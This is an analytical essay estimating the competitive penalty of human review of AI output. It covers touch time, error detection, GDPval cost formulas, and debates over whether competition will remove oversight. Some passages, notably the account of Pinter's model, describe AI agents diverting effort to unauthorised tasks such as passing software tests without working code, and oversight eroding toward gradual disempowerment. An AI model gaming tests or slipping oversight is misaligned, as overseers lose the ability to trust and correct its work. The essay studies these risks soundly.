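# Estimating the competitive penalty of human review from its measured costs

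## What is measured and what has to be estimated

Many firms now let software make decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, freeze an account or release a change to a computer program. Some of these firms use human review, in which a person checks each automated decision or output before it takes effect and can change it. Review takes time and adds to the wage bill, and a firm that uses it may face an unreviewed rival, which uses the same automated system without human review. The competitive penalty is what the first firm loses in margin, market share or chance of survival because it reviews and its rival does not.

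A firm can look up most of its review costs, but not the competitive penalty, which depends on how customers and rivals respond and on what would have happened if the firm had never used review. Calculating the penalty from the costs requires several estimates, some of them little better than guesses.

### What a firm's records contain

Ordinary business systems record four relevant figures. The first is touch time, the minutes a reviewer spends working on one decision. The second is the reviewer's wage, which comes from payroll and, multiplied by touch time, gives the labour cost of a review. The third is elapsed delay, the total time review adds before the customer gets the result, including queueing. The fourth is the share of decisions that reviewers change.

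Touch time can be much shorter than elapsed delay. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system the insurer runs in Australia for small claims over food that spoils in a power cut. Seven AI agents check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, calculate a payment and give a summary to an employee, who makes the decision. The agents finish in less than five minutes, but the whole claim takes between a few hours and a day. An employee wouldn't need a day to approve a few hundred dollars for spoiled food, so much of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting. Allianz does not break that time down, and part of it may come from the payment rather than the review.

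Software firms keep unusually good records of this kind. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company through 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that wait for approval. They timed the whole cycle, from the first saved work to the close of the request, and also the part that begins with the first human review. Both intervals can include time when no one is working on the request, so neither measures touch time. Automated accounts produced about 38% of the review entries, which the researchers had to remove before timing the human reviews. They also separated reviews that contained a written comment from silent approvals. Over the period, the share of requests with a commented review fell from about 39% to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%, so a completed review in the log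 may represent a careful reading or a single click.

The share of decisions changed is the easiest of the four figures to misread. The figures that matter commercially are the error rate, which is the share of automated decisions that are wrong before review, and the detection rate, which is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers catch and correct. Suppose reviewers change 2% of decisions. They may have caught two thirds of the errors of a system that is wrong 3% of the time, or a fifth of the errors of one that is wrong 10% of the time. Some of their changes may also have overturned correct decisions. Only a separate audit of finished work can distinguish these cases. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, centres its method on such an audit, in which the auditor checks final work done with and without AI assistance and does not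 know which is which.

Researchers disagree about whether detection depends on touch time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in the main US food-aid programme. It varies the time per AI flag from 5 minutes down to 2.5 and up to 10, but keeps the set of errors that a check can correct fixed, so the time affects only cost. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent, quickly at first and then more slowly. Lijo's assumption looks more realistic for a person reading a file. A firm that reports a fall in touch time as a pure saving is assuming that shorter reviews catch just as many errors.

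A firm that had all of these figures still would not know whether it had lost any customers. Similarly, He and colleagues caution that their counts are evidence that developers did not game the company's target, but do not measure what the added code was worth.

### Three meanings of competitive penalty

Suppose review adds a few dollars to the cost of each sale. The firm can hold its price and accept a lower margin, or raise its price and lose market share to the rival. If the pressure on profits lasts long enough, the firm may also become more likely to leave the market. People who warn that review is uncompetitive may mean any of these outcomes, and they often do not say which.

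Economists met the same ambiguity when they studied pollution rules, where compliance costs are also easier to observe than market effects. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2014), in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness*, distinguish a firm's "ability to earn", its capacity to increase profit, from its "ability to sell", its capacity to increase market share. They point out that one policy can improve some indicators and worsen others, and that most studies had looked at each indicator separately. The UK government's *UK Business Competitiveness and the Role of Carbon Pricing report* uses a single definition, the ability to gain and keep "a profitable, sustainable market share relative to rivals". That is a reasonable description of success, but a firm can fall short of it on profit, sustainability or market share.

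The distinction also helps prevent double counting. A firm that absorbs the whole cost of review has a lower margin but keeps its sales if customers do not mind the delay, while a firm that adds the whole cost to its price keeps its margin on each sale but makes fewer sales. An analyst who adds the full margin loss from the first case to the full lost sales from the second counts the same cost twice.

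A cost gap alone does not give the probability that a firm will fail, so exit has to be estimated from separate evidence. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) studied industries in which they could observe producers' prices and quantities separately. They concluded that technical efficiency and demand have separate effects on survival, and that earlier research had conflated the two. A firm with higher costs but loyal customers may therefore outlast a lower-cost firm with weak demand.

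### The chain from cost to outcome

Seven quantities, in this order, connect a reviewer's minutes to the fate of the firm.

1. Review cost per decision is touch time multiplied by the wage, plus any supervision and software. Firms can measure it.
2. Review cost per unit sold depends on how many reviewed decisions go into one sale, which may be one, a hundred, or a fraction if reviewers see only some cases. Dividing it by the total cost of the product sold gives the cost share of review. The divisor is not the cost of running the AI, which may be a tiny part of the whole. A firm with decent accounts can measure this too.
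3. Credit for errors caught is the money that review saves. It needs the error rate and the detection rate, which an audit can supply, and the cost of an uncaught error, which is harder, because complaints and lawsuits arrive late and some customers leave without a word. Analysts usually assume a figure for that cost. An alternative is to work out the break-even error cost, the cost per uncaught error at which review exactly pays for itself, and let readers judge whether real errors cost more.
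4. Customers' cost of delay is the elapsed delay turned into money. The hours come from timestamps. The value of an hour is normally an assumption, unless the firm has run an experiment with faster and slower service.
5. Price response has two parts. Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that a firm adds to its price. Price elasticity is the percentage change in a firm's sales when its own price rises by one percent. Analysts tend to borrow both from other products or other industries.
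6. Market share follows from the gaps in price, speed and quality, given some model of how customers choose between the firms. The model is an assumption even when every number in it is sound.
7. Survival depends on the profit that remains, on the firm's reserves and on how long the gap lasts. Hardly anyone measures this link for human review.

The good data therefore cover the items at the top of the list, while the worry about competition concerns those at the bottom. Studies of pollution rules often used the first two items to stand for the rest. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe compliance cost as a share of value added as a popular proxy for how strict a regulation is, and they judge none of the available methods very robust. The UK government similarly finds that official screens that rank industries by carbon intensity and exposure to trade capture one element of competitiveness but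 miss the size of the cost shock and the dynamics of competition.

Errors in the assumptions also multiply. If the value of an hour's delay and the price elasticity are each uncertain by a factor of two, the estimate of lost sales can be off by a factor of four, even if the firm has timed its reviewers exactly.

### Compared with what

The size of the penalty depends on what human review is compared with. Lijo restates figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, that show how much this matters. A human expert needs 404 minutes to do one of the tasks. GPT-5 drafts an answer in about 4.5 minutes, and an expert takes 109 minutes to review it. Review takes 27% of the time the expert would need to do the task alone, so it appears to leave a large saving in time. But it takes about 24 times as long as the model's drafting, which makes it a large addition compared with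 using the model alone.

Published savings mostly use the older all-human process as their baseline. Allianz's 80% cut in processing and settlement time for spoiled-food claims is measured against the days such claims used to take. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court cases with an AI assistant were 24% to 34% faster than people without one. Both results give a firm good reason to adopt the technology, but they don't help it much once its competitors have done the same, because neither measures how much faster or cheaper the work would be with no person involved.

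The opposite baseline, a rival with no human review, is the cleanest but probably not the most common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes written without AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. In open-source projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written changes accepted with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the roughly 14% for changes written by people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, human review fell from 89% of pull requests to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. These studies measure different things, so they do not establish a trend, but in each, some changes were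 reviewed and others were not.

Partial review also exists outside software. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company settled 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent a case to a person when the system was uncertain. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that decides routine cases automatically and keeps a human reviewer for a subset of managed accounts, where a false alarm would do the most harm to a real business. A firm that reviews every case has only the cost of the extra reviews as a disadvantage against such a rival. If the rival reviews 70% of its cases at the same cost per case, that disadvantage is 30% of what the firm spends on review.

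A firm's own account sometimes leaves unclear which decisions people review. In describing its spoiled-food system, Allianz says that it never automates a payout decision. In its later account of Australian claims of the same size, it mentions only that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. If people review only those potential rejections, an ordinary approved claim has no review delay, so the two descriptions lead to different estimates.

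A rival may also replace people with automated checks, which have their own costs. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services and calculated how much of the output a person would still have to inspect to keep errors at or below 1%. A person would have to inspect all of it when the tool gave no indication of its confidence, and 49% when the tool cited its sources and stated a confidence. Having the tool check its own work in a second pass lowered the share to 44% and took 2.3 times as long as the plain version (22 seconds instead of 10). The study is small, its documents are mostly synthetic, and the 1% limit did not hold in 4 of the 20 configurations with self-checking. The results suggest that automated checks add seconds where human review adds hours, but still leave much of the output for people to inspect.

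Even when the rival is known, its sales don't show what the reviewing firm would have sold without review, because review affects the rival too. When a reviewing firm raises its price, some of its customers move to the unreviewed firm, which may then raise its own price. *Estimating the effects of regulation when treated and control firms compete* studies this problem in the European Union's carbon market, which covers some plants in an industry and exempts others. The usual method compares the change in regulated firms with the change in exempt ones, but when the two groups compete, it cannot in general recover even the sign of the effect. Using a method that allows for the spillover, the paper estimates that the scheme raised annual sales at regulated French manufacturers by 6–9%. Human review may not have the same effect, but a firm that estimates its penalty from the difference between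 its own growth and its rival's faces the same statistical problem.

### An invented example

Two imaginary firms decide claims for insurers, who are their customers. Both use the same AI, charge the same fee and start with half the market. Only one adds a human review of every claim. All the figures below are made up, and the last column shows where a real firm would have to look for its own.

| Input | Value | Source in a real firm |
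|---|---|---|
| Fee per claim | $50 | Price list |
| Variable cost per claim without review | $40 | Accounts, plus an estimate for errors |
| – of which running the AI | $0.50 | Supplier's bill |
| – of which expected cost of errors | $4.50 | Error rate times cost per error |
| Touch time | 6 minutes | Review log |
| Reviewer's wage | $40 an hour | Payroll |
| Review cost per claim | $4.00 | Touch time times wage |
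| Elapsed delay | 5 hours | Timestamps |
| Error rate | 3% | Independent audit |
| Detection rate | 60% | Independent audit |
| Cost of an uncaught error | $150 | Estimate |
| Value customers put on an hour's delay | $0.20 | Estimate |

The other $35 of variable cost covers the rest of the work on a claim. Most of the five hours is time in a queue. When an error gets through, the firm that made the decision bears the $150. Reviewers in this example never turn a correct decision into a wrong one, an assumption that favors review because real reviewers sometimes do. Neither firm knows yet how many insurers would switch over a difference in price or speed.

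## Three views of what review costs imply for competition

Suppose the reviewing firm in the claims example published its figures of six minutes of touch time, $4.00 a claim and five hours of delay. Pessimists would expect the firm to lose its customers to the rival that skips review, and human review to disappear. Optimists would expect the firm to keep checking claims, perhaps more selectively, because errors also cost money. A sceptic would say the figures support neither forecast. The optimists accept more of the pessimists' argument than their conclusions suggest, and much of the remaining disagreement between them is about facts.

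### Competition will remove human review

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. They argue this would happen through ordinary decisions, including companies' decisions about how closely to supervise their software.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about companies' investment, supply chains and resource use. Once that happens, they argue, a manager who has to approve each decision delays it without improving it. A firm that insists on strict oversight then falls behind firms that hand over authority, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive".

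Growth widens the cost gap between a firm that has people check everything and a rival that does not. The first firm has to hire more reviewers as its sales rise, and a good reviewer takes years to train, while the rival can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power. Investors who want fast growth therefore have a reason to prefer the rival. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, few of which have an equivalent for AI systems. When people expect machines to take over a skill, they stop learning it and firms stop teaching it, which would make competent reviewers harder to find.

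Kulveit and colleagues doubt that laws or customers will stop this, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence the law, and people who have lost their wages have less to spend at firms they approve of. They write of decision-makers in general: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

This argument concerns the direction of the effect and doesn't estimate how large the disadvantage is or when it becomes decisive. It also depends heavily on the reviewer adding nothing, which may not be true yet. In the claims example, reviewers catch more than half of the AI's errors, so they contribute something as well as causing a delay. The assumption comes closer to being true as the AI's error rate falls.

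Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put a similar idea into a mathematical model. They imagine every task in the economy lined up by difficulty, from 0 to 1, and give each task two costs:

- Cost to automate = *i* / *K*, where *i* is the task's difficulty and *K* is the amount of computing power and reusable knowledge available.
- Cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the wage of an expert, *t* is the feedback time and *S* is the expert's stock of experience.

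Feedback time is how long it takes for the result of a decision to show whether it was right. A mistake in code may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years. An experienced person can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it, so *S* lowers the cost.

Firms automate a task when the cost to automate is below the wage. They can afford to check it when the cost to verify is below the verification budget, *B*, the most anyone will pay for the check. Tasks that pass both tests form what Catalini and colleagues call the Safe Industrial Zone. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify form the Runaway Risk Zone. As computing power, *K*, grows, the share of tasks worth automating rises towards 100%. The cost to verify does not depend on *K*, so the Runaway Risk Zone expands.

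The model also shows how verification may become more expensive. Experience comes from doing the work, and it fades without practice. If AI does half of the routine work people learn from, and no simulated practice replaces it, the stock of experience eventually halves. At an unchanged wage, the cost to verify then doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. Hiring better experts may not solve the problem, because their pay can rise faster than their efficiency. A reviewer with 50% more experience who costs twice as much raises the cost to verify by a third. Reviewers' corrections also become training data, which makes their work easier to automate.

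Catalini and colleagues think many firms will use output they cannot check, because a firm often bears only part of the harm its errors cause. In their account, each firm spends on verification until the last dollar spent saves it a dollar of its own losses. It ignores losses to others, so it checks less when it bears a smaller share of the harm. The problem is worse when buyers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work. They won't pay extra for a check they cannot see, so the cheaper product drives out the better one. Economists call this a lemons market, after used cars with hidden faults. It is the paper's most direct explanation of how a firm that reviews its work could lose to one that doesn't, even though the review is worth the money.

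Replacing reviewers with a second AI system may not help either. The measured cost of checking falls, but if the two systems have the same blind spots, the second will miss many of the first's errors.

The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, rather than deriving them from supply and demand. They also assume that the spread of AI reduces human practice. The central result, that verification falls behind, follows largely from including computing power in only one of the two cost formulas. They did not calibrate the core model on data from firms, and the curves in its diagrams use illustrative values. The model therefore doesn't estimate how much unverified work firms use today or how fast that amount is growing.

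In the paper's model, better monitoring can reduce the cost to verify by shortening feedback time, and training can reduce it by adding to experience. MIT Sloan's press summary of the paper, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), instead describes the time a person needs to check AI output as "fixed by biology".

The cost to verify also differs from anything in a review log because it rises with how long someone is answerable for a possible error, even if the inspection took minutes. For the claims firm, that period might include the months before a customer complains about a wrongly refused claim. Six minutes of touch time may therefore understate what the firm takes on when a person signs off a decision. But the unreviewed rival makes the same kinds of error and catches fewer of them, so the long wait is a disadvantage of review only if signing off brings a liability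 that the rival escapes.

Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will keep hiring experts to review work where failure is expensive for the firm itself, such as in healthcare, financial services and defence. Where failure would cost a firm little, they expect it to forgo expert oversight of any task that is too expensive to check. Even firms that hire experts will have to check only samples of their AI output, because it can grow much faster than the supply of experts. Catalini and colleagues also think buyers will pay more for work with credible proof of how it was produced, and that some firms will compete on their ability to guarantee results. A firm that skips review may also lead only temporarily. One precursor of the danger they describe is the 2021 collapse of Zillow Offers, a home-buying business whose pricing algorithm overvalued houses and built up losses that were hard to see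 at first. A careful competitor in such a market has to survive until the errors are discovered.

### Oversight will survive in cheaper forms

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they nevertheless concede much of the case against human review. They write that if a person has to approve every AI decision, most of the benefit of automation disappears. Either the person then starts approving decisions without checking them, or a less safe competitor wins.

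On one view, human approval of every decision is an extreme form of oversight, and other forms can survive competition. A firm can audit a system before using it and at intervals afterwards. It can monitor the system as it runs and call in a person when something looks wrong, or have the system pass uncertain cases to a person. It can also limit the system's permissions, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that stops everything when a safety limit is crossed.

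For insurance claims, these methods would cost less than checking every file. The firm might audit a sample of finished claims each month, stop automatic payments if the daily total jumps, and let customers reopen a refused claim. None of these would delay an ordinary claim. Some happen after the decision has taken effect, so they are not human review in the sense used here. A firm that adopts them may stay competitive by giving up part of the protection that review offered.

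Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep people in control mainly for commercial reasons: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." One of their cases is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical software company Epic. It appeared accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but was no use in practice. A firm that dropped review because of such tests would have underestimated the tool's error rate.

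They also doubt that speed matters in most work. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with narrow tools and people keep control of the whole system. If they are right about most products, the delay from review will lose a firm few customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets do not always reward care. They list American industries where companies competed by cutting safety, including garment making, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. They argue, much as Catalini and colleagues do, that firms could push the cost of accidents onto others and that customers could not judge safety for themselves. Regulation ended this kind of competition by making firms bear those costs. Kulveit and colleagues would object that companies enriched by AI may prevent such regulation, so this part of the dispute is as much about politics as economics.

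Self-driving cars are the main modern evidence in the essay. Waymo deployed cautiously, had the best safety results and became the market leader. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and was about to shut down when the essay appeared. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these outcomes. That is plausible, especially for Cruise, but the comparison covers only four companies, and the outcome for one of them, Tesla, was not settled. It also does not separate the effect of human review from that of safety culture in general. Regulators could take a careless car company off the road, and few claims handlers or software firms face the same kind of threat. The essay itself names social media as an industry that did not follow this pattern.

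In a later essay, Unger and Narayanan go further in criticising the usual form of review. They argue that much of what people call a "human in the loop" is really delegation, in which a person gives an instruction, walks away and comes back to check the result. They want people to steer the system while it works. That would require AI that responds quickly and shows its intermediate steps, and they treat both as open research problems. If firms worked this way, touch time would be harder to measure, because there would be no separate review to time.

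*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, self-described rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, focuses on how strong the competitive pressure is. Its author wants to compare the pressure to "compete viciously" with people's selfish reasons for keeping control, and finds the pressure less convincing when they imagine particular cases. Governments can regulate companies. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so they may be able to coordinate, and well-aligned AI systems could warn their owners of the danger.

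These points apply less well to an ordinary firm. The notes are about whether everyone could lose control, including the heads of the leading governments and AI companies. A few dozen powerful people might agree to hold back, but thousands of claims handlers would find that much harder. The author also says that a person could compete by letting AI systems make money with "0 oversight". The owner would then keep the profits, but human review would be gone. The notes give a reason to doubt that competition will take wealth from its human owners, but little reason to think human review will survive.

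*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a more formal challenge. It questions whether firms that ignore the harm they do to others necessarily buy too little checking, as many people would assume. In Pinter's model, each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which can use it for productive work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a software test without producing working software. Owners can pay for verification, which makes diversion less rewarding for the agent.

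Pinter holds the amount of AI capacity fixed and concludes that people might not be better off if all owners bought more verification. An owner that verifies more gets more useful work from its AI, and its firm profits at the going wage. But if all owners do this, their demand for workers raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so each owner gains less than it expected. A small coordinated cut in verification would improve human welfare if diversion harms only the firm where it happens. If diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, extra verification has a benefit that owners overlook, and the overall effect can go either way.

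In one numerical example, owners buy enough verification to cut the weight agents put on the unauthorised task by about 56%, but the agents still divert about 37% of their capacity. The inputs are illustrative, but the example shows that a sensible owner may buy a good deal of verification and still leave much of the problem in place.

The result gives limited support to the idea that review can survive competition. All the firms in the model are identical, so none can win customers by skipping verification. Pinter's example of verification is a hidden test that an agent cannot prepare for, which is closer to an automated check than to a person's approval. His cost formula also makes the first small amount of verification almost free, so every owner buys some, whereas the first human reviewer costs a wage. He judges "too little" by the welfare of people in general, not by whether a careful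 firm stays in business. He also finds that shifting some spending from AI capacity to verification would raise welfare when there is a shared risk.

In the claims example, the form of oversight can determine whether review leaves a firm worse off. Reviewing every claim costs $4.00 a claim and saves $2.70 in errors (3% × 60% × $150), so the firm is $1.30 a claim worse off before any cost of delay. Suppose instead that the firm cut coverage, the share of claims that a person sees, to 50%, and that the AI could pick out the half of claims that contained 90% of its errors. Review would then cost an average of $2.00 a claim and save $2.43. The firm would be 43 cents a claim better off than its unreviewed rival, and half its customers would have no review delay.

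This gain depends on the system being good at identifying its own doubtful cases. If the half it picked contained only half the errors, review would save $1.35 at a cost of $2.00 and lose money again. Having to inspect half the work is plausible, since Ahuja's tests on financial documents gave a similar share for the better configurations. The gain also depends on the firm paying for its own mistakes. If it bore only half of the $150, even well-targeted review would save only about $1.20, which is also less than it costs. Selective review thus answers part of the pessimists' case, but not their point about liability. What follows still assumes that the reviewing firm has 100% coverage.

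### Present figures support neither conclusion

The sceptical position draws more on researchers' cautions about their own numbers than on a theory. Sceptics mainly object that firms record how long review takes but seldom record how it affects the business.

The same record can fit opposite interpretations. Human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied. A pessimist could say that pressure for speed is driving people out, while an optimist could say that the company learned which changes need a person. The log cannot settle this because it does not record whether more faults reached customers or whether the company gained any business. In open-source projects, meanwhile, the share of AI-written changes accepted without review fell sharply, so someone who looked only at those figures might conclude that review was becoming more common.

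Touch time is just as ambiguous. If the claims firm's reviewers halved their time per claim, review would look more affordable, but it might have become the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of the same problem in the wider debate about AI. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The count of users was accurate but a poor guide to the economic effect, and an accurate count of review minutes may be a poor guide to the economic effect of review.

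Public figures also leave out firms that have given up review, which have no touch time to report, and firms that have failed. This selection bias could make review look cheaper than it is for a typical firm, although other reasons for publishing or withholding figures might have the opposite effect.

The available theories do not make up for the missing data. Catalini and colleagues have no estimates from firms. Pinter obtained some of his numbers by asking four large language models, three times each, for plausible values. The models' central answers imply that agents divert between about 1% and 7% of AI capacity. He notes that this low figure is largely an input to the exercise, and that he could not confirm exactly which model versions had replied. He describes the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating his model from data on what AI agents do.

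Scepticism has limits, though, because touch time and wages do cap one part of the penalty. If the claims firm keeps its price and its customers, a review that costs $4.00 cannot take more than $4.00 from its $10 margin on each claim. This cap rules out some of the more alarming claims about wages alone, but it does not cover customers who leave because of the delay. A manager who has to decide this year whether to keep review can reasonably use such a figure, even if it is no basis for predicting what will happen to an industry.

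Better evidence is possible for at least some of the steps between review and competition. A firm could review a random sample of its claims, send the rest straight to customers, and compare the cost of errors and the number of clients who renew in each group. That would show how review affects sales at one firm. To learn whether review affects survival, researchers would have to follow many firms for years, including those that close.

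### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about terms. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strict human oversight, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a person approving every decision, and Pinter discusses checks that don't have to involve a person. The first two groups both expect full human review of everything to lose in many markets, but they disagree about whether selective checks and other controls can replace it.

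They also have different futures in mind. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI that outperforms people across most cognitive work, leaving reviewers little to add. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than people using AI, except in a few areas. Today's review logs cannot settle which view is right, but tracking how detection and error rates change as systems improve would help.

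The remaining differences concern facts that firms and researchers could, at least in principle, establish.

| Question of fact | Findings that would favour removal | Findings that would favour survival |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the product's total cost is review? | A large share, or one that grows as AI makes the other work cheaper | A share too small to affect prices much |
| How do customers respond to delay? | Many switch to save a few hours | Few notice, or only doubtful cases have to wait |
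| What are the caught errors worth, and who pays for the others? | Errors are rare or cheap, or outsiders bear the losses | Errors are expensive and the firm pays for them |
| Which firms report their costs? | Firms that found review too expensive have dropped out of the data | Reporting firms resemble the others and have modest costs |
| How does a cost gap affect prices, sales and survival? | Buyers cannot see the review, and money moves quickly to the cheaper firm | Buyers pay more for checked work, or other differences between firms matter more |

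## Review cost as a share of total cost

Pessimists expect review to make up a large or growing share of a product's cost, while optimists expect the share to stay small. OpenAI has published review costs for many kinds of office work, and a formula for how much of AI's advantage in speed and cost remains after a person checks its output. However, the formula compares AI with human workers, not with a competitor that uses AI without review.

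### What a review costs in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled outputs from an AI model and a human expert. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred its output.

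The task writers reported how long each task takes, and other experts checked their estimates. The average was 404 minutes, which costs $361 at the median US wage for each occupation. The researchers measured review time with software that recorded how long graders spent on their first assessment of a task. This averaged 109 minutes, or $86.

The formula, which the paper calls "try 1 time, then fix it", describes an expert who lets the AI attempt a task, reviews the draft and does the whole task again if the draft is not good enough:

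Expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the win rate and *H* is the time an expert needs without AI. The same formula with dollars in place of minutes gives the expected cost. The results for GPT-5, which had a win rate of 39%, are as follows.

| Step | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 writes a draft | 4.5 | $0.76 |
| An expert reviews it | 109 | $86 |
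| An expert redoes 61% of tasks | 246 | $220 |
| Total with AI | 360 | $307 |
| Expert without AI | 404 | $361 |

GPT-5 produces a draft 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than the expert does the work. After including review and the redoing of unacceptable drafts, the process is only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than the expert working alone. Redoing adds more time than review does. If every draft had been acceptable, the process would have been about 3.6 times faster than the expert, even with review.

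Using a weak model can make the work slower. The process saves time only if the model's win rate exceeds about 28%, because review takes more than a quarter of the time an expert would need to do the task alone. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of its comparisons, reviewing and redoing the work took longer than having an expert do it alone.

Experts can also ask the AI to try again instead of doing the task themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that with unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would make the work 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper, since another attempt and review take 113 minutes and an expert needs 404 to do the task. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. They think this assumption underestimates the savings, because an expert would improve the instructions after a failure. It could also overestimate them if a model keeps failing at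 the same tasks.

The formula assumes that every failed draft must be completely redone. When another group of experts examined the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Most often they called the output acceptable but weaker than the human's. If only the bad drafts needed redoing, the process would be about 2.2 times faster. Lijo gives a range from 1.12 times, if failed drafts need a complete redo, to 3.56 times, if they need almost no correction.

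But using averages makes the AI look better than it is. Models win less often on long tasks, which take the most time to redo. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average task time doesn't account for this, so redoing everything that failed would cost more than $220.

### Higher success rates and the limit on speed

Better models reduce the amount of work that has to be redone, but in this formula they don't reduce the amount of review. The table below keeps GPT-5's drafting time and cost fixed and changes only the success rate.

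| Success rate | Minutes per task | Times faster than an expert | Cost per task | Times cheaper than an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 360 | 1.12 | $307 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 315 | 1.28 | $267 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 194 | 2.08 | $159 | 2.27 |
| 85% | 174 | 2.32 | $141 | 2.56 |
| 100% | 113 | 3.56 | $87 | 4.16 |

A perfect model would make the work at most 3.56 times faster, or about 3.7 times faster if it also produced drafts instantly. Lijo compares this with Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

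Models have improved a great deal since the 2025 paper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, GPT-5.4 83.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. These scores include ties, unlike the 39% for GPT-5. Counting ties, the best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. A firm would presumably accept a draft as good as an expert's, so it seems reasonable to use the newer scores in the formula. With those scores, AI with full review now appears to be a little more than twice as fast as an expert alone, if drafting and review times have not changed.

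Later rankings compare models with each other, so they do not provide a success rate for the formula. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Newer models do not always do better on these tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor on an earlier version of the test, although Astra did better on the company's overall index.

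Drafting times have changed too. Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of experts, compared with 90 times for GPT-5. That could mean up to 37 minutes per draft, which would lower the limit on speed to about 2.8 times that of experts. The extra time costs little in wages because a reviewer can do other work while the model drafts, but the customer has to wait longer.

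Review may become faster as well. In Lijo's model of checking, a sensible reviewer spends less time as the AI improves, and each tenfold fall in the error rate saves the same number of minutes. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a fall from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes. Once errors are rare enough, the reviewer stops checking. GDPval's 109 minutes comes from graders who looked at the output of 2025 models, so it may overstate the review time for current drafts. These sources contain no updated figure for the same tasks, and reviewers may not adjust their effort as Lijo's model assumes.

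The time people take to do the tasks without AI is also uncertain. The GDPval paper reports an average of 9.5 hours for the 220 tasks in its summary statistics but 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in its cost analysis, possibly because the longer figure averages several people's estimates. With 9.5 hours as the baseline, the maximum speedup would be about 5 times.

Many experts now use AI themselves. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compares the recorded times of experts who did GDPval tasks with and without AI. Those with AI took about 23% less time, including the time they spent on instructions, checking and corrections, so they were about 1.3 times faster. This speedup is close to the formula's estimates for GPT-5. The AI model GLM 5.2 also matched or exceeded their work only about half as often as it did the work of unaided experts. Another AI model judged these comparisons,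 and it agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 test cases. If its verdicts are right, the experts with AI also did better work, and the GDPval formula doesn't count that gain in quality.

### Comparison with an unreviewed rival

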